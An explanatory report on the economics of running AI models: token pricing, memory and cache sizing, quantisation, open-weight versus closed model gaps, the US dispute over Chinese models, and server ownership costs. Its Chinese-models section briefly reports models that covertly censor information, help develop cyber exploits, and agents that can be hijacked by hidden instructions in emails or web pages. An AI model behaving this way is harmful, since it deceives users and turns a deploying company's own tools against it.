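# Renting or owning the hardware that runs AI models: costs, data sensitivity and chip supply

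## What are the ways to run an AI model, and who controls what in each?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Training fixes billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which store what the model has learned. Running the trained model, which engineers call inference, requires a machine that holds these numbers and calculates with them. The machine usually contains accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs).

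An organisation can pay a provider to run a model at a price based on the amount of text processed, rent accelerators by the hour, or buy accelerators and run the model itself. Its choice of model limits these options. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is available only through its maker or the maker's licensed partners, so customers cannot run it on their own hardware. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

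### From prompt to answer

Software splits the text of a request into tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token of English text is about four characters or three quarters of a word, so 100 tokens are about 75 words. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare ones tend to be split into several. In Cook's *The difference between tokens and words*, for example, "trumpet" is one token and "flugelhorn" is four.

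Providers also charge by the token, with one price for input tokens and another, usually several times higher, for output tokens. Models that reason before they reply generate tokens that the customer never sees. OpenAI bills those as output, so a short reply can cost far more than its length suggests.

The model handles the tokens in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, often limited by the speed of arithmetic, according to Ma and Patterson (2026) in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. This pass produces the first token of the answer and fills the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model does not have to reprocess the conversation at every step.

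In the second phase, decode, the model writes the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the accelerator reads the model's parameters from memory again, along with the growing cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) explains that the accelerator uses each parameter once and then has to wait for the next. Much of its arithmetic capacity therefore goes unused, and the speed of memory limits how fast the model can write.

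A rough calculation shows how tight this limit is. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each. NVIDIA lists a total memory bandwidth of 64 terabytes (TB) a second for its DGX B200, a server with eight GPUs, or 8 TB a second for each GPU. One GPU therefore needs about 17.5 milliseconds to read the model once. Plain decoding reads the whole model for each token, so a single conversation can get at most about 57 tokens a second, however fast the chip can multiply. One read can serve many conversations at once, which is called batching, so each token costs less on a busy machine than on a quiet one.

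Large operators have another advantage because they often run prefill and decode on separate machines, each suited to its phase. A personal computer often has to do both on the same chips, as *HyPAIC* (2026), a design study for such computers, points out.

### Why memory decides what fits

Memory matters before speed, because its capacity "determines the minimum hardware to hold a model," Ma and Patterson write. The first part of the memory needed is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one occupies. At two bytes, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 GB, which a good consumer graphics card can hold, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama needs 140 GB. Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, reduces the memory needed. At one byte per parameter, the same Llama model needs 70 GB, and *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan,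 Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) assigns it to a single 80 GB accelerator. Some methods use only three or four bits per parameter with little loss of accuracy.

The cache comes on top. Patel and Singh give its size in bytes, for one conversation at two bytes per number, as

2 × L × h × d × n × 2

where L is the number of layers in the model, h the number of key-value heads in each layer, d the size of each head and n the number of tokens in the conversation. The first 2 counts keys and values separately, and the last is the two bytes. For Llama 3 70B the result is 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at about 128,000. Every simultaneous conversation needs its own cache, so ten of the long ones would take some 429 GB, three times as much as the model. Hardware plans that count only the parameters come out too small. Pan and colleagues, for instance, place a model with 32 GB of parameters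 on a consumer card with 32 GB of memory, which leaves no room for any conversation.

The largest open-weight models are too big for a single data-centre server. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a routing step picks a few specialised sub-networks, or experts, for each token. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, it picks 16 of 896 experts, and only 104 billion parameters are used for each token. This reduces arithmetic and memory traffic but doesn't save memory space, because all the experts have to stay loaded. Moonshot stores most of the parameters in four bits, but the download is still 1.56 TB, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), written when the weights came out in July. That is more than the 1.44 TB of memory on the eight GPUs of a DGX B200 server. Moonshot recommends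 running K3 on 64 or more accelerators.

At the other extreme, phones cannot use the fast stacked memory of data-centre chips, and they run models that have far fewer parameters and handle shorter conversations.

### Seven arrangements, from least to most control

An API here means a provider's service that runs a model on request and charges by the token. A GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. The table lists the main arrangements, ordered roughly by how much the customer controls.

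| Arrangement | Who owns the hardware | Who can see the data | How payment works | Who bears the cost of idle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model by API | The provider or its cloud supplier | The provider, within its retention rules | Per token | The provider |
| Open-weight model by API | The hosting company or its cloud supplier | The host, within its retention rules | Per token | The host |
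| GPU rented by the hour | A cloud company | The customer, and the cloud company unless its design prevents it | Per GPU-hour | The customer during the rental, the cloud company otherwise |
| GPU reserved for a year or more | A cloud company | As for hourly rental | A fixed commitment | The customer |
| Owned server in rented data-centre space | The organisation | The organisation; the landlord has physical access only | Purchase, plus monthly rent for space and power | The organisation |
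| Owned server on the premises | The organisation | The organisation | Purchase, plus power, cooling and upkeep | The organisation |
| User's own device | The user or employer | The user, and whoever administers the device | Purchase of the device, plus electricity | The user or employer |

**Closed model by API.** In September 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and $0.10 and $0.50 for its small model GPT-6 Luna. Some closed models have more than one seller. The price tracker CloudPrice also lists Astra on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. The customer's text goes to the provider's machines. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, but by default it keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Customers need OpenAI's approval to exclude their content from those logs.

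Paying by the token normally leaves the cost of quiet hours with the provider. Large customers can take that cost on in return for guaranteed capacity. Microsoft sells reserved throughput in units, with a minimum of 15 at $260 each per month, or $3,900, according to IntuitionLabs' *Hosted AI APIs vs Self-Hosted Models* (2026). (IntuitionLabs sells private inference, so it has an interest in the comparison.)

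**Open-weight model by API.** Several companies can sell access to the same model. When Moonshot released K3's weights, seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, and most of them matched Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A customer can switch hosts and keep the same model. An old version can also remain available after its maker stops offering it. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* announces that the company will retire the earlier K2 models from its own service by the end of December 2026, but anyone who has the K2 weights can keep running them.

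An open-weight model's licence can still give its maker some say over who may compete to host it. K3's licence, for example, requires a business that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

**GPU rented by the hour.** The customer chooses the model, installs the software that serves it and decides what to log. In September 2026, IntuitionLabs found prices for an NVIDIA H100 chip ranging from $2.69 an hour at RunPod, a specialist GPU cloud, to $12.29 at Microsoft. What the cloud company can see depends on how it built its servers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its current system gives employees no way to log in to a customer's server or read its memory. This is AWS's own description of its design, and it gives no assurance about peer-to-peer marketplaces, where the machine may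 belong to a stranger.

The customer can return the GPU at any time, which limits how much they pay for idle hardware. But a service that must be available at all hours needs a GPU running the whole time, even when no one is using it.

**GPU reserved for a year or more.** Long reservations are the main business of CoreWeave, a "neocloud" (a newer cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs). Its customers generally sign multi-year "take-or-pay" contracts, which means they pay for the agreed capacity whether they use it or not. CoreWeave's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual filing with the US securities regulator, puts the average term at about five years, and its *2025 Annual Report* puts the earlier average at four. A customer with a five-year commitment carries much of an owner's risk but has no machine to sell at the end.

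CoreWeave has in turn passed part of its risk to NVIDIA. Under a $6.3 billion deal, NVIDIA must buy capacity that CoreWeave's customers leave unused through 2032, as Bloomberg Law reported in *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025).

In **colocation**, an organisation buys its own server and rents data-centre space for it. A server with eight H100s cost $250,000 to $320,000 in August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. US rents were roughly $196 to $250 a month per kilowatt in the second half of 2025. The landlord's staff can cut the power or pull out a disk, but they have no password to the system.

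**Owned server on the premises.** The organisation houses the server itself and takes on the work a data-centre landlord would otherwise do, such as supplying the up to 14.3 kilowatts that a DGX B200 draws and removing the heat. Pan and colleagues credit on-premises operation with full control of privacy. This holds for outside providers, but the organisation's own staff and any intruder on its network can still reach the data.

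**User's own device.** When the model runs on the phone or laptop where the data arises, the text doesn't have to leave the device. *Strategic Decision Framework for Enterprise LLM Adoption* (2025) lists lower delay and better privacy among the advantages. Idle capacity hardly matters, since people buy phones and laptops for other reasons. The user keeps control of the text but is limited to a small model.

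The last three arrangements make up local deployment, in which the model runs on hardware that the organisation or its users control. Running it on the device itself is called edge deployment.

### "Cloud or owned" is three comparisons

Published cost studies use "self-hosted" and "cloud" inconsistently. In *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a "self-hosted" model runs on GPUs rented by the hour from a cloud provider. IntuitionLabs applies the term to both rented and owned GPUs, while Pan and colleagues study only hardware that the organisation owns. "Cloud" can mean renting a GPU or paying per token. A finding that self-hosting saves money is of little use until the reader knows which options the study compared.

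The simplest comparison is between owned hardware and rented GPUs, because both can run the same model and software. The result then depends on the cost of the machine and the number of hours it is needed.

The same open-weight model can be run by a host and used through an API, or run by the user on their own hardware. A host can fill its machines with requests from many customers, which a single owner may not be able to do. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that the same models cost 2 to 26 times less on an owned server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs than by API. One test run with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B cost $92.07 by API and $6.85 on the server. The server's cost per token depends on its measured throughput, so the saving holds only if the owner keeps the machine about as busy as it was when throughput was measured.

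Switching from a closed model's API to owned hardware also means switching models, so part of any saving may reflect a weaker product. The time needed to recover the hardware's cost also depends heavily on which closed model it replaces. Pan and colleagues calculated that four accelerators running Qwen3-235B would pay for themselves in 4.3 months against Claude-4 Opus, but in 34 months against GPT-5. Across all their pairings, the payback time ranged from 0.3 to 69.3 months. Their calculation favours owning because it assumes that the organisation would otherwise buy as many tokens as its hardware could produce, and because it leaves out staff and maintenance costs.

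*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports an even wider spread. Running small models on consumer cards was 40 to 230 times cheaper than budget APIs and 3,000 to 15,000 times cheaper than a frontier model, but these ratios count only electricity. The paper estimates that hardware costs about ten times as much as electricity, so including it cuts the ratios to roughly a tenth.

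An invented example shows how one organisation can get different answers. Suppose it uses 750 million input tokens and 250 million output tokens a month, and that an owned server with eight H100s would cost it $10,000 a month with everything included. At the 2026 prices above, and at the $3.99 per GPU-hour that IntuitionLabs found at the cloud company Lambda in September, its alternatives would cost:

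| Alternative to the $10,000 server | Monthly cost | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s rented around the clock | about $23,300 | Owning |
| Kimi K3 by API | $6,000 | API |
| GPT-6 Astra by API | $20,000 | Owning |
| GPT-6 Luna by API | $200 | API |

In the second row, the API is cheaper and also offers a larger model than the organisation could run itself, because K3 would not fit on the server. In the first row, the cheaper option depends on how many hours the GPUs are used. If the organisation needed them for only eight hours on each of 21 working days, renting would cost about $5,400, which is less than owning.

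## Which models can be run on owned hardware, and what is given up?

The best open-weight model of late 2026 came out about two months after the first closed model of equal ability. Few buyers can run the open-weight model, because it needs more than one data-centre server. Models that fit on a laptop are further behind the best closed models. How much ability an owner gives up therefore depends largely on how much memory they can afford.

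### Which machine holds which model

A billion parameters take up 2 GB at 16 bits each, 1 GB at 8 bits and 0.5 GB at 4 bits, and each conversation needs more memory for its cache. The table applies these figures to four models from the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs kept by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. The last column gives the cache size for one conversation of 100,000 tokens, at two bytes per number.

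| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Cache for one long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domyn Edge | 3.9 billion | 7.9 GB | 3.9 GB | 2.0 GB | 9.9 GB |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | 6.6 GB |
| Mistral's model of October 2026 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | 8.3 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 3.4 GB |

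Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger than this, because they also hold scaling factors and usually keep a few parts of the model at higher precision. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested compressed coding models and found that going from 16 to 4 bits shrank the files by a factor of about 3.4 instead of 4. At that ratio Qwen3.8 27B takes up 16 GB.

A high-end phone has 12 to 16 GB of memory, which the operating system and other apps share. Domyn Edge fits when compressed to 4 bits per weight, but not together with the cache it needs for a long document. Twelve of its layers use the whole conversation, each with 8 key-value heads of size 256, so every token adds 2 × 12 × 8 × 256 × 2 = 98,304 bytes to the cache. At 100,000 tokens the cache takes about 9.8 GB, five times the size of the compressed model. At 8,000 tokens it takes about 0.8 GB, which fits on a phone.

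A laptop with 32 GB of memory can hold Qwen3.8 27B at 4 bits and still have room for a long conversation. On a consumer graphics card with 32 GB, the model also fits at 8 bits, but the remaining 5 GB is only enough for one conversation of at most about 75,000 tokens. The uncompressed version needs an 80 GB data-centre accelerator. NVIDIA's larger Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with 120 billion parameters, takes 60 to 70 GB at 4 bits, so a workstation with a 96 GB card can run it.

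Trillion-parameter models need a server. One with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory. Mistral's model at 4 bits would leave about 50 GB of that free, allowing for the actual file being larger than its nominal 4-bit size, and six long conversations would fill the remaining space. A DGX B200 has 1.44 TB, so it can hold the same model at 8 bits with room for about fifty long conversations. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, has 1.1 trillion parameters and also fits on a DGX B200 at 8 bits. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as K3, does not fit on one even at 4 bits.

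Caches have shrunk a great deal. The cache for a long conversation takes 3.4 GB with Kimi, but about 33 GB with Llama 3 70B, a much smaller model from 2024. A very large model still needs expensive hardware, but smaller caches let many more people share it once it is loaded.

### What 4-bit compression costs in accuracy

Most tests compare a compressed version of a trained model with the 16-bit original. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) reports this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B on four benchmarks. The model kept 97 to 98% of its average score in two common 4-bit formats, INT4 and NVFP4, and 94 to 97% in a third, MXFP4, so the choice of format matters about as much as the decision to compress. In INT4 and NVFP4, the score for school mathematics fell from 85.1 to between 80.5 and 82.7, while the score for common-sense sentence completion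 fell by about a point.

Compression reduces performance more on harder reasoning. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) compressed models of the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families and found little change on general tasks at 4 bits but larger drops on problems such as those from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Small errors can compound over a long chain of steps. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost a great deal, and 3-bit compression made results worse throughout. Low-bit models also tend to write more tokens while reasoning, which offsets some of the time that compression saves.

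Compression can also harm coding agents in ways that accuracy scores don't show. *Beyond Accuracy* tested four models on programming-contest problems, letting them run their code and try again. Compression caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of them, although the 32-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower throughout. But the 7-billion-parameter model, which had often solved problems on the first attempt, relied much more on retries after compression. The test covered only one benchmark and one programming language, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

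Owners can also compress the cache. Halving it to 8 bits makes room for twice as many conversations but lowers accuracy a little more. In *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits kept 96.3% of its original accuracy with one method and 97.0% with another. With an 8-bit cache as well, it kept 95.0% and 95.3%.

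For summaries, data extraction and ordinary drafting, 4 bits is a sensible default. A buyer who needs a small model to do difficult mathematics should try 8 bits first. The largest models may not require this choice. K3's weights, for example, are mostly 4-bit already, and there is no more accurate 16-bit original.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. He measured each open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo had 323 points and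 was 177 days behind.

This kind of lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag is also counted from public releases, and the labs may have had models that good for some time before releasing them.

A gap in points can widen even faster. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' other scale, the Intelligence Index, when it first appeared on Moonshot's API on October 23. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Six weeks later, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

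In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI used its own index to estimate that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January, a gap in ability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was longer for some skills. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in October. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months.

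Two government bodies tested the older GLM-5.2, which came out in June. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall and to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cybersecurity. That puts the lag at about six months overall and four in cybersecurity, whereas Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity than overall. Because results vary this much between sets of tests, a one-month difference in lag means little.

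The measured gap depends more on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results from 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions can end up in training data. An organisation's own work is more like a private benchmark, so eight to ten months is the safer figure to plan with.

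All these lags are for the largest models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a single consumer graphics card matched the frontier "within a year or less."

### When the gap matters

A model six months behind the frontier is good enough for any task that frontier models did well six months ago. Sorting messages, summarising support calls and pulling fields out of forms are mostly tasks of this kind, and a better model adds little. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open models will gain ground in this sort of repetitive automation. But an earlier issue describes how the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

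The gap matters most for tasks close to the limit of what any model can do, such as long programming jobs, finding security flaws or difficult visual reasoning. A weaker model may fail halfway through, and checking and redoing the work can cost more than was saved on computing.

Many organisations will want to use both open and closed models. The delivery company DoorDash gives what its co-founder Andy Fang calls "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6 and keeps Anthropic's Fable for harder tasks, according to Startmag, citing the Financial Times. Fang says the combination performs better and costs less than using Anthropic's models alone. An owner who splits the work this way needs a much smaller machine, but still depends on a provider for the hardest tasks.

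### The economics of running models on phones and laptops

Edge deployment avoids the cost of idle hardware only if the model fits in the memory the owner would have bought anyway. If a company orders laptops with twice the memory to run a model, it should count the difference in price as a cost of AI.

Memory speed limits these devices too. The next table shows upper limits in tokens per second, calculated by dividing typical memory speeds by the size, at 4 bits, of the parameters active for each token. Actual speeds are lower because the chip also reads the cache and the software adds delay.

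| Device and assumed memory speed | Model | Read for each token | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, 80 GB a second | Domyn Edge | 2.0 GB | 40 tokens a second |
| Laptop, 150 GB a second | Qwen3.8 27B | 13.5 GB | 11 tokens a second |
| Laptop, 150 GB a second | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (30 billion parameters, 3 billion active) | 1.5 GB | 100 tokens a second |
| Consumer graphics card, 1,800 GB a second | Qwen3.8 27B | 13.5 GB | 130 tokens a second |

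Eleven tokens a second is faster than most people read, which is adequate for a short reply. It is too slow for a model that reasons at length before answering, because 5,000 hidden tokens would take at least seven and a half minutes. Mixture-of-experts models suit laptops much better. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, for example, needs slightly more memory than Qwen3.8 27B but reads only a tenth of its parameters for each token. Nanbeige 4.2, a small Chinese model, saves memory by running through its 22 layers twice, but this does not reduce the arithmetic.

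The electricity to run a model on a phone costs almost nothing, but the battery limits how much text it can generate. If a phone draws an extra 5 watts while generating 40 tokens a second, a million tokens would take about seven hours and use 35 watt-hours, roughly two full charges. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about half a cent, compared with 50 cents for a million output tokens from GPT-6 Luna.

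An individual user won't notice a saving of 50 cents, but an app's developer might notice the total across all users. If a million users each generate 100,000 tokens a month, the bill at Luna's output price is $50,000 a month. Running the model on the users' phones moves nearly all the work to hardware and batteries that the users have paid for. But the developer has to accept a weaker model, because phones need small models at low precision, the combination that lost the most in the reasoning tests.

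### Closed models on the customer's premises

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, so the makers of closed models rarely let the weights leave machines they trust, but there are exceptions. Since 2025 Google has offered its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, which runs in customers' own data centres and can work without an outside connection. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Arrangements like these keep prompts on site, but the customer can only use the model, not move it to other hardware. They mostly suit governments and large regulated companies, which can negotiate terms.

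Some models' weights are free to download but not to use in business. Raschka's gallery lists a non-commercial licence for Motif 3 Beta, a Korean model with 314 billion parameters, and a research-only licence for the small Instella-MoE. Qwen3.8 27B and Domyn Edge have the permissive Apache licence, and DeepSeek's V4 models have the similarly permissive MIT licence. Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own licence. A buyer should read the terms before ordering hardware for a particular model.

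### The dispute over Chinese models

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and some American politicians want companies to stop relying on them. On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published the results of a seven-month investigation. The committees compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They accuse Chinese developers of collecting American models' outputs to copy their abilities, and describe the free release of weights as a strategy to make other countries dependent.

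The committees also accept that companies have good commercial reasons for their choice. They found that American developers offered no open-weight model with the price and performance businesses wanted. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee quoted the company's chief executive, who had called Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap." Fortune (2026) reported that Fang said a Moonshot model gave DoorDash "better quality" at a "cheaper cost."

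IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that customised Qwen models help Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges a day between its assistant and its guests and hosts, and summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. It also reports that DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 on each, though neither company has paid a Chinese developer.

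Running a Chinese model on one's own machines is different from sending data to a Chinese service, though much of the public argument confuses the two. Under DeepSeek's policy for its online chatbot, the company stores personal data in China and may disclose it to the authorities there, according to *Why nations need to be wary of China's cheap AI* (2026), a summary of an article in The Guardian. A company that downloads DeepSeek's weights sends DeepSeek nothing. The weights are a file of numbers, and only the software around them can open a network connection. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, which the committees themselves say substantially reduces the risk of data going directly to China.

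Running a model locally does not change what it learned in training. The committees' April letter cites an earlier finding by the Select Committee that Chinese models "covertly censor and manipulate information" as Chinese law requires. That is a serious fault in a tool that answers questions about politics or history, but a minor one in a tool that summarises complaints about holiday flats. The November report adds that the models' security behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. This is hard to confirm or rule out, but a company that gives a model access to its systems should limit that access wherever the model comes from. CAISI's tests found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyber exploits and refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but seemed potentially more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. Resistance to hijacking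 is probably the most important of these for a business, because an attacker who hides instructions in an email or a web page could make the company's own agent act against it.

Buyers may not know that they are using a Chinese model. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an outside developer identified the Moonshot model. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. They also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Private companies can still use these models, although some government departments have banned them, according to Slashdot's summary of a CNBC report.

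In Smalley (2026), *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that companies will always put a lower initial cost before security. Chinese experts in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, call the investigation politically motivated and warn that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

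Chinese models are harder to replace the more deeply a company has built them into its systems. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one, embedded in a larger system, would take six months. American buyers also have a better alternative now that Amazon has released Ergo's weights, which it did eleven days after the report came out. Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure, but it fits on one server and uses 55 billion parameters for each token, compared with Kimi's 104 billion.

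## What does an owned accelerator cost per hour?

An organisation that bought a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs in late 2026 and kept it for four years would pay roughly $5.50 per GPU-hour. This is the total cost of ownership: purchase, finance, power, space, staff, support and cover for breakdowns, minus the server's resale value. A B200 server is a useful reference because it can hold trillion-parameter models such as Amazon's Ergo.

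The formula is

cost per available GPU-hour = yearly cost ÷ (number of GPUs × 8,760)

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, so eight GPUs supply 70,080 GPU-hours. "Available" means that the machine is ready for work, whether or not anyone uses it. If it stands idle half the time, each useful hour costs twice as much.

Most of the yearly cost comes from buying the equipment. The calculation is the same as for a level loan repayment:

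yearly equipment cost = (P − S ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ) × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

P is the purchase price, S the resale value, r the yearly cost of capital and n the life in years. For equipment bought for $686,000 and resold for $130,000 after four years, with a 10% cost of capital, the result is about $188,400 a year.

### The yearly bill for one server

| Item | Assumption | Per year | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
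| Server, less resale | $650,000, resold for $130,000 | $130,000 | $1.86 |
| Network and storage | $36,000, no resale value | $9,000 | $0.13 |
| Finance | 10% a year | $49,400 | $0.70 |
| Support contract | 12% of the server's price | $78,000 | $1.11 |
| Staff | A quarter of an engineer who costs $200,000 | $50,000 | $0.71 |
| Space | 14.3 kW at $220 per kW a month | $37,800 | $0.54 |
| Power and cooling | 10.7 kW at 18 cents per kWh | $16,900 | $0.24 |
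| Cover for breakdowns | Two weeks' rental of eight B200s | $15,100 | $0.22 |
| **Total** | | **$386,200** | **$5.51** |

The server's price is an estimate, because NVIDIA publishes no price list and sellers' quotes differ widely. Lenovo's *On-Premise vs Cloud* (2026) gives $550,475 as the usual sale price in June. In late October, the reseller ViperaTech listed a similar machine at $792,000 (*Supermicro 10U NVIDIA HGX B200 AI GPU Server (SYS-A21GE-NBRT-G1)*). In *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, Ferreira (2026) reported prices there of up to $3.4 million for the B300, the next model up, or five to six times the US level. That implies a US price of about $570,000 to $680,000, although Lenovo charged $785,607 for a B300 server in June. An estimate of $650,000 for the B200 is within this range, but a buyer could easily receive a quote $100,000 higher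 or lower.

The price covers more than GPUs. Supermicro's ready-made B200 server, for example, comes with 2.3 TB of ordinary memory, eight fast network cards and 11.4 TB of drives, enough to store several large models. The extra $36,000 is an allowance for a switch, cables and backup storage. A cluster would need a far larger allowance because its servers have to exchange data at high speed.

The 10% cost of capital is about what CoreWeave pays on unsecured five-year bonds, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026). An organisation that pays cash also has a finance cost, because it could have used the money elsewhere.

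Lenovo's figures imply an average power draw of 10.7 kW, less than the DGX B200's maximum of 14.3 kW. A data centre also uses electricity for cooling and power conversion. Lenovo puts the industry average at 1.5 kWh in total for each kWh that reaches the computers, so if electricity is 12 cents per kWh, each kWh the computers use costs 18 cents. But Lenovo's calculation adds 18 cents for cooling to the 12 cents for electricity. Since 18 cents already covers both at that ratio, Lenovo may have counted the electricity twice.

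The space line uses roughly the middle of the US range for late 2025. Landlords usually charge for the power capacity a tenant reserves and bill the electricity separately, so this line uses the maximum draw. Lenovo allows only $1,500 a month for a rack, about half as much.

The support cost of 12% a year also comes from Lenovo, which wants owning to look cheap and so has little reason to exaggerate it. Some buyers may pay less, since the reseller Exxact includes a three-year warranty on parts and labour in its price.

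The two weeks of breakdowns and the quarter of an engineer are assumptions. The rental price of $5.61 per GPU-hour comes from 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026), a machine-written article based on figures from the data company Silicon Data. An owner can rent a replacement only if one is available, and in early 2026 short-notice GPUs had sold out. An owner who cannot risk an outage therefore needs a spare machine. One spare for every twenty servers adds about 5% to the equipment cost, but a spare for a single server doubles it.

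The bill leaves out paid software. In October 2025 Exxact charged $4,950 per GPU for a year of NVIDIA AI Enterprise, NVIDIA's supported software package. That would add 57 cents per GPU-hour. Open-source software can run the same models without that fee.

Useful life, purchase price and staff affect the total most. The next table changes one input at a time, but support and resale value are fixed percentages of the server's price, so they change with it.

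| Change | Cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| None | $5.51 |
| Two-year life, no resale value | $8.46 |
| Four-year life, no resale value | $5.91 |
| Six-year life, no resale value | $5.07 |
| Server costs $417,000 | $4.21 |
| Server costs $792,000 | $6.30 |
| One full-time engineer for the server | $7.65 |
| Support at 5% a year | $4.86 |
| Capital at 5.9% a year | $5.21 |
| Electricity at twice the price | $5.75 |

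Doubling the price of electricity adds only 24 cents an hour. Shortening the accelerator's life to two years adds almost $3, while lengthening it to six saves less than 50 cents.

Lenovo itself calculates a cost of only $3.18 per GPU-hour for the same kind of server. It used the lower June price, spread it over five years and left out interest and staff.

### Why server prices rose in 2026

In September 2025 Exxact offered a basic server with eight B200s for $335,088. Colfax, another reseller, charged $417,314 for a configured one in January 2026, and Lenovo's price in June was almost a third higher than Colfax's. In August, the European reseller Servermall listed a price of €568,887 before tax on its page *NVIDIA B200 GPU Servers*. Prices clearly rose, but these quotes don't show exactly how much because the machines differ in memory, processors and warranty. At Colfax's January price, the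 reference machine would cost $4.21 per GPU-hour instead of $5.51.

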